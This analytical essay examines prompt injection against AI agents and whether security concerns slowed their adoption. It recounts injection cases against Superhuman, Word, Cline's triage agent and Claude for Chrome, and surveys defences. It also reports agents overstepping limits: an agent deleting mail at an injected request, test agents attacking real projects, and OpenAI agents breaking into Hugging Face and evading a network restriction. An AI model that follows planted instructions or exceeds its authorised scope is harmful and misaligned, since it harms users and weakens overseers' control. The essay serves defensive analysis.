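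Similar reports followed every few weeks in 2026, and Willison collected many of them. In January a planted email led the mail program Superhuman to send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial or medical, to an outsider's form. In July Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's ordinary chat. The makers fixed both flaws. Later that month Håkon Måløy described hidden text that makes Microsoft's assistant in Word copy it into the next document, where it can act again. Greshake and colleagues had predicted such self-copying injections three years earlier. Microsoft had 144 days before Måløy published but found no fix for the whole class of attack.

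*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July demonstration by Manifold Security in which another extension in the same browser could fake the user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's mail and documents, without any planted text. The agent's permissions made this ordinary software flaw serious. Researchers have also planted false memories that an agent acts on weeks later, but IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that attackers do not yet use the method widely.

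### Attacks by real attackers

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used another AI agent to sort bug reports sent in by strangers. The researcher Adnan Khan warned the company that an attacker could use the title of a report to take over the sorting agent and indirectly expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline did not act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of its product. The attacker could have installed anything on users' machines, but Willison wrote in March 2026 that the tampered version did nothing worse than install OpenClaw.

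In June 2026 thieves took over the Instagram accounts of well-known people by asking Meta's support chatbot to link new email addresses to them. It is doubtful that this was prompt injection, since the thieves asked directly and hid no instructions. The thefts still show the risk of letting a language model change account details without checking who is asking.

Willison reports that during a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an AI agent wrote a prompt injection, hiding an instruction for other people's coding agents in a bug report. The institute had deliberately switched off the models' filters against hacking and given them internet access. Some agents attacked real software projects that they apparently took for part of the exercise. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

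Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 free software components between July and October 2026. They included tools and "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities or written instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions appeared in 22% of the flagged tool servers and 26% of the flagged skills, and that 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions to send data out. These percentages cover only components that Ox had already marked as suspicious, so they do not measure how common malicious skills are overall. The findings show that people are planting such text for agents to find. Of the malicious components, 82% had never had a clean version, so the usual precaution of comparing a suspicious update with the previous version was not possible.

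Google's security team searched an archive of public web pages for injected text and reported its findings in spring 2026. Most of the text was pranks, attempts to influence search results, or notices to keep AI programs away. Malicious examples had increased by about a third in three months, but few were sophisticated. Neither Google nor Ox counted victims, and a planted instruction causes harm only if an agent with the right permissions reads and follows it.

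Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster with a coding agent comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but noted in May that it had not yet happened. Florêncio and Herley's explanation of why criminals leave weak systems alone may apply here, since writing an attack for one company's agent takes effort, and stolen files are harder to turn into money than bank passwords. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed, because an agent that leaks a document usually still finishes its task.

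In an essay that Willison discussed in December 2025, Rehberger worries that companies mistake a lack of visible attacks for security. He borrows sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" for how organisations that skip a precaution and get away with it come to treat skipping it as normal, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger accident. The critics of SERVE feared the same thing about a trial without visible attacks.

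### Four answers for AI agents

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, and in February 2023 Greshake and colleagues described the form that threatens agents. Almost nobody used AI agents at either date. Agents are therefore as clear a case of known insecurity as email, but they came into wide use three years after the warning, compared with twenty years for email.

Nobody has yet documented a large harm. The tampered version of Cline and the stolen Instagram accounts are the nearest candidates, but both were small compared with the attack on Dyn or the break-in at RSA.

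Default protections have changed only in part. Anthropic made its automatic check the default in Claude Code in August 2026, almost four years after prompt injection was named. OpenAI's strictest protection, Lockdown Mode, has been available since June 2026 but is off by default. Neither fixes the underlying weakness, and both companies acknowledge that some attacks will get through.

In its strong form, the claim that agents must wait for security implies that they would not reach mass use while specialists still called the problem unsolved and serious. But programmers adopted them anyway, and two in five large companies were expanding their use of agents while OpenAI and Schneier were saying that no complete solution was in sight. The strong form is false for coding agents, and the McKinsey figures are strong evidence against it for business in general.

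The spread of agents can't be explained only by their having become resistant enough to prompt injection. That would explain why people chose Opus 5 with every safeguard switched on, but millions of people also use OpenAI's agents, although an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against the best version of GPT-5.6 as against Opus 5. In 2025, more than a quarter of large companies were already scaling up their use of agents, even though one in nine attacks on Anthropic's browser extension succeeded in Anthropic's own tests.

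They can reply more convincingly by pointing to the kind of use that has spread. People adopted agents fastest for coding, where tests of Opus 4.6 found far fewer successful attacks than in computer use. McKinsey's 40% may include many agents that read only a company's own documents and can send nothing out. The other 60% of large companies may have held back because of security, cost or unreliable results, and the percentages alone don't show which.

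## What insecurity has held back in AI agents, and where the historical comparison fails

As the weak form of the claim predicts, companies may have given their agents less to do because of prompt injection, even if they did not wait for a solution to it. The best-documented case is Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that Anthropic released in stages, publishing a test result with most of them.

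### How Anthropic loosened its browser agent

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the limits Anthropic placed on its browser agent in August 2025. Testers chose which sites the agent could enter, and it had to ask before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic barred it from some categories of website, including financial services, and advised testers to keep it away from legal and medical information. Testers could switch on an experimental mode in which it asked less often.

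Anthropic ran its attacks in that mode, using 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios. In one, an email that claimed to be from the employer told the agent to delete mail for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent did so without asking the user. The new safeguards stopped that attack, but about one attack in nine still succeeded. Willison (2025) called this a catastrophic failure rate and found it hard to imagine that releasing such a tool was a good idea.

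| Stage | Who could use it | Successful attacks, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 testers on Max, an expensive plan | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Everyone on Max | About 1% |
| By late August 2026 | Every paid plan, no longer as a trial | None against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% against Fable 5, on a harder test |

By the last stage, the automatic check from Claude Code had replaced the user's approval of every action, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Anthropic says in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that its defences gave it the confidence to release the extension generally. Permissions grew as measured resistance improved, as the weak form predicts.

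The measurements were less solid than they seemed. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Anthropic's November release, warned that 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. When Anthropic's newer models reached zero on the old test, the company replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. Opus 4.5, its November model, failed against these 16.7% of the time with that month's best safeguards. The two tests differ in other ways, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the 1% seems to have shown mainly how well the agent resisted attacks that Anthropic already knew, and the zeros of 2026 may also not hold up against new attacks.

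### Two permissions out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a general rule for such limits. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes text from sources it cannot trust.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

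Willison's "lethal trifecta" is about data theft. Meta's third property is broader because an agent can also do damage without sending data out, for example by deleting files or placing orders.

An agent that answers Ana's mail has all three, so she would have to give one up:

| Property removed | How the agent would work | What Ana would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from senders she trusts | Help with mail from anyone new |
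| B | It works in an account with no private data | Nearly everything she wanted it for |
| C | It drafts replies, and she approves each one | Much of the time it was meant to save |

The first option requires knowing who sent a message, which email still cannot guarantee. A criminal who takes over the account of somebody Ana trusts would get through. The third option depends on Ana's attention. Human reviewers in Anthropic's trial of Claude Code refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and if Ana did no better, she would stop about one attack in seven. She might do better, since a reply to an unknown address is probably easier to notice than a harmful command. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody to ask, will not fit the rule.

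Other jobs lose less from these limits. In Meta's examples, a research agent browses the open web in a sandbox where it is not logged in to anything, and a coding agent works on a company's own systems but reads only material whose authors the company has checked. Neither needs all three properties to be useful. This may help explain why agents spread faster in programming than in personal errands, although some coding agents do read unchecked material. The attack on Cline began with a bug report that any stranger could file.

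### Did companies block AI browsers?

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers such as Atlas and Comet until they could manage the risks. A month earlier, Hurley (2025) had reported in *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy* that IT staff were considering a ban. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists prompt injection among Gartner's reasons, along with concerns that agents would book the wrong flights through bad reasoning, that confidential data would end up on AI companies' servers, and that employees would have the browser complete their security training for them. A browser that resisted every prompt injection would still have most of these problems.

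Nobody seems to have counted the companies that followed the advice. Soon after Atlas came out, 27.7% of companies had at least one employee who had downloaded it, according to data from the security company Cyberhaven reported by TechIntelPro. Atlas was on 1.7% of company Macs. The share of companies can be high even when few employees install a program. If one employee in a thousand installs it, a company with 1,000 employees has a 63% chance of being counted.

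Companies do block AI products, but usually only particular ones. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports that nine in ten organisations block at least one generative AI application, yet in a survey of 400 IT and security staff commissioned by Google Cloud, 92% said their organisations allowed public generative AI. Blocking is also incomplete. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* finds that 47% of workplace conversations with AI go through employees' personal accounts, which the employer cannot supervise. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* says that a company can easily ban Atlas or Comet but would struggle to restrict Chrome, which now has Google's assistant built in. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing browser, but the difficulty is real for any company whose staff already work in Chrome.

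Agents with broad permissions, other than AI browsers, kept spreading. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) found that three general-purpose desktop assistants, which can read local files and carry out actions, had 43% more users in June 2026 than in January. All of the growth came from Claude Desktop, because use of the other two fell. *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026) reports that Claude Code went from negligible use to being used in 75% of organisations in a year, though this figure too may include organisations where only a few people use it.

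### What companies say is stopping them

Most surveys on this subject come from companies that sell security. Docker, whose software isolates programs from one another, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision-makers. Forty percent called security their top obstacle in building agents, while 60% said their organisation already had agents in production, a third of those at an early stage. The published figures do not include the overlap between the two groups.

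TechIntelPro's *Apono 2026 Report* (2026) found that 98% of respondents surveyed by Apono, which sells software that controls access permissions, said security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. This figure counts a company that added one review step the same as one that cancelled half its plans. It is good evidence that security has some effect almost everywhere, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

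NeuralTrust, which sells protection for agents, found in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) that 72% of organisations had deployed agents or were scaling them, and that 73% of security chiefs were very or critically concerned about the risks. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* gives the sample as more than 160 security leaders. If both percentages describe the same respondents, the two groups must overlap, and at least 45% of respondents were seriously worried but had agents anyway. One in five also reported a breach involving an agent, mainly through prompt injection or exposed data. If that is accurate, many incidents never become public, but respondents decided for themselves what to call a breach.

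Prompt injection is hard to isolate in such answers. When Okta's *Survey* asked buyers about their concerns, 83% chose leaked data and 80% chose agents with too much access, while prompt injection ranked lower. But injection is one way data leaks, and excess access makes it serious. In a KPMG survey that Cybersecurity Dive covered, 44% named cybersecurity and employee misuse as their most serious problem, up from a third in late 2025. Respondents may worry more because they now use more agents.

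### Delays with other causes

In June 2024 Apple announced a personalised Siri that would search a user's mail and messages and act inside other apps, but in March 2025 it postponed the feature. Willison (2025) had "a hunch" that security was involved, since the new Siri would combine private data, strangers' messages and the power to act. But *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) reports a different explanation from Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi. He said the first design worked but could not reach the quality customers expected, so Apple moved to a second one. He did not mention prompt injection. A company might rather admit to a quality problem than a security problem, so his account does not disprove the hunch, but nothing public supports it.

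Apple released its new Siri without waiting for a solution. Researchers told Apple in October 2025 that they could manipulate the model on its phones in 76% of 100 tests, and Fox News' *Is Apple Intelligence on your iPhone really secure?* reports that Apple strengthened the protections in a later update. When Apple presented the new Siri in June 2026, Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that it still had the whole trifecta. The new Siri arrived with the iPhone's new operating system on 14 September, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* describes it as a beta with a waiting list. Apple left iPhones in the European Union out of the launch, but it blamed competition law for that.

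OpenAI halted some work on agents in 2026 for safety reasons other than prompt injection. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The following month OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot, after which OpenAI suspended other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No outsider had planted instructions for these agents, so recognising every injected email would not have stopped them, although limiting their permissions might have. OpenAI told security teams in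 *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take.

Early agents also failed at ordinary tasks when no attacker was involved. This makes confirmation prompts less clear evidence, because a company selling an agent would want it to ask before paying even if the only risk were booking the wrong flight. Anthropic's website blocks are better evidence for the weak form, because the company introduced them as a defence against injection.

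### Windows 95, SQL injection and the missing repair

Steve Newman compares AI agents with Windows 95 in Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*. Microsoft let every program on Windows 95 access every file because thousands of older programs relied on that freedom. Microsoft and the antivirus companies could only block one trick after another. When antivirus programs began to look for files that had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused gaps inside files, so their length didn't change. Newman sees the same contest today as developers add filters against known prompt injections. He traces both cases to the same cause: general-purpose tools are useful because they can do almost anything.

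He says the comparison fails on how to fix the problem. In 1995 computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system, and the hard part was moving Windows users onto one. Nobody, he says, knows how to design a secure language model "even in principle". He describes Windows NT as the replacement that Microsoft designed in response, but NT went on sale in 1993, two years before Windows 95. Most people bought the less secure system even though Microsoft was already selling the safer one.

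David C finds a similar history in SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and the attack is now rare. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, and that no fix for it will be as complete as parameterised queries were for SQL injection.

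For the strong form, the missing repair matters less than one might expect. Sellers of Windows and owners of websites did not wait for a good repair that was available, so a more distant one is unlikely to make sellers of agents more patient. Sellers lose more by waiting for a repair that may never come than for one that exists. The missing repair matters more after a disaster. Microsoft could switch on a firewall and website owners could rewrite their queries, but the makers of agents may be able to do little except take permissions away.

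Newman may also overstate the contrast. Attackers can still hijack a program on a secure operating system, but the system limits what the hijacked program can do. Some agent designs attempt the same. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an agent that has just read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do in Ana's accounts, which is almost nothing.

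Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, worked out a more flexible design in 2025. Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice:

1. One model sees only her request and writes a fixed plan, which is to find the invoice, read the amount and account number, and pay.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the two values.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan, keeps track of where each value came from, and applies rules before any money moves.

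If a line in the email asks for Ana's bank statements, nothing happens, because the plan has no step for sending them. If somebody has forged the invoice, the software can detect only that the account number came from an email, not that it is false. It then has to ask Ana, so she is confirming payments again. The design cannot help if she says "do whatever the plumber's email asks", because no one can write that plan before reading the email.

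In the team's tests, agents with this protection completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it. The drop is small, but test tasks have clear goals, and much of a personal agent's appeal is that it can handle vague requests. Newman concludes that such designs either seriously restrict how people can use agents or only make attacks harder. Agents therefore do have something like the secure operating system of 1995, but in their case the restrictions limit the very abilities that people are paying for.

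### Other differences, and which way they cut

The company behind an online agent can update every user at once, whereas many owners left the free patch for Code Red uninstalled for weeks, and many hijacked cameras never got a patch. Fast updates shorten the life of each attack, which weakens the case for delaying release. They help less with OpenClaw and other agents that people run on their own machines. They also block one attack at a time, and customers using the same model share its weaknesses, so a new attack may work on all of them on the same day.

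Much of the loss from a hijacked agent will probably fall on whoever deploys it. Hijacked cameras were used to attack strangers, but a hijacked office agent leaks its own company's files. Buyers therefore have a reason for caution that camera owners lacked, which favours the weak form. However, people kept buying Windows even after worms struck their own machines. Some of the harm from agents also reaches others, since company files contain customers' data and, in Meta's example, an attacker uses a hijacked mail agent to send phishing messages to its owner's friends.

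Large companies, unlike households, have security departments that can refuse a product, much as election boards could refuse internet voting. These departments do seem to slow adoption. Cyberhaven found that 42.3% of employees at companies with up to 1,500 staff used web-based AI tools in June 2026, compared with 31.5% at larger ones, and considers lighter review at the smaller companies a likely reason. But a company, unlike an election board, may fear losing customers to faster rivals if it waits, and its employees can turn to personal accounts.

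Harm from agents could also come sooner than it did with personal computers. Newman points out that these went on sale in the late 1970s and viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years later, and he wasn't surprised that attacks on agents were still rare in 2025. He doesn't expect them to stay rare for as long, because attackers can now use machine learning to rewrite a failed attack automatically, although defenders have also learned to spot malicious patterns faster. If a disaster came early, many companies could still do without agents, as offices could do without Wi-Fi in 2001. The longer attacks stay rare, the more work will depend on agents by the time anyone has a strong reason to restrict them.
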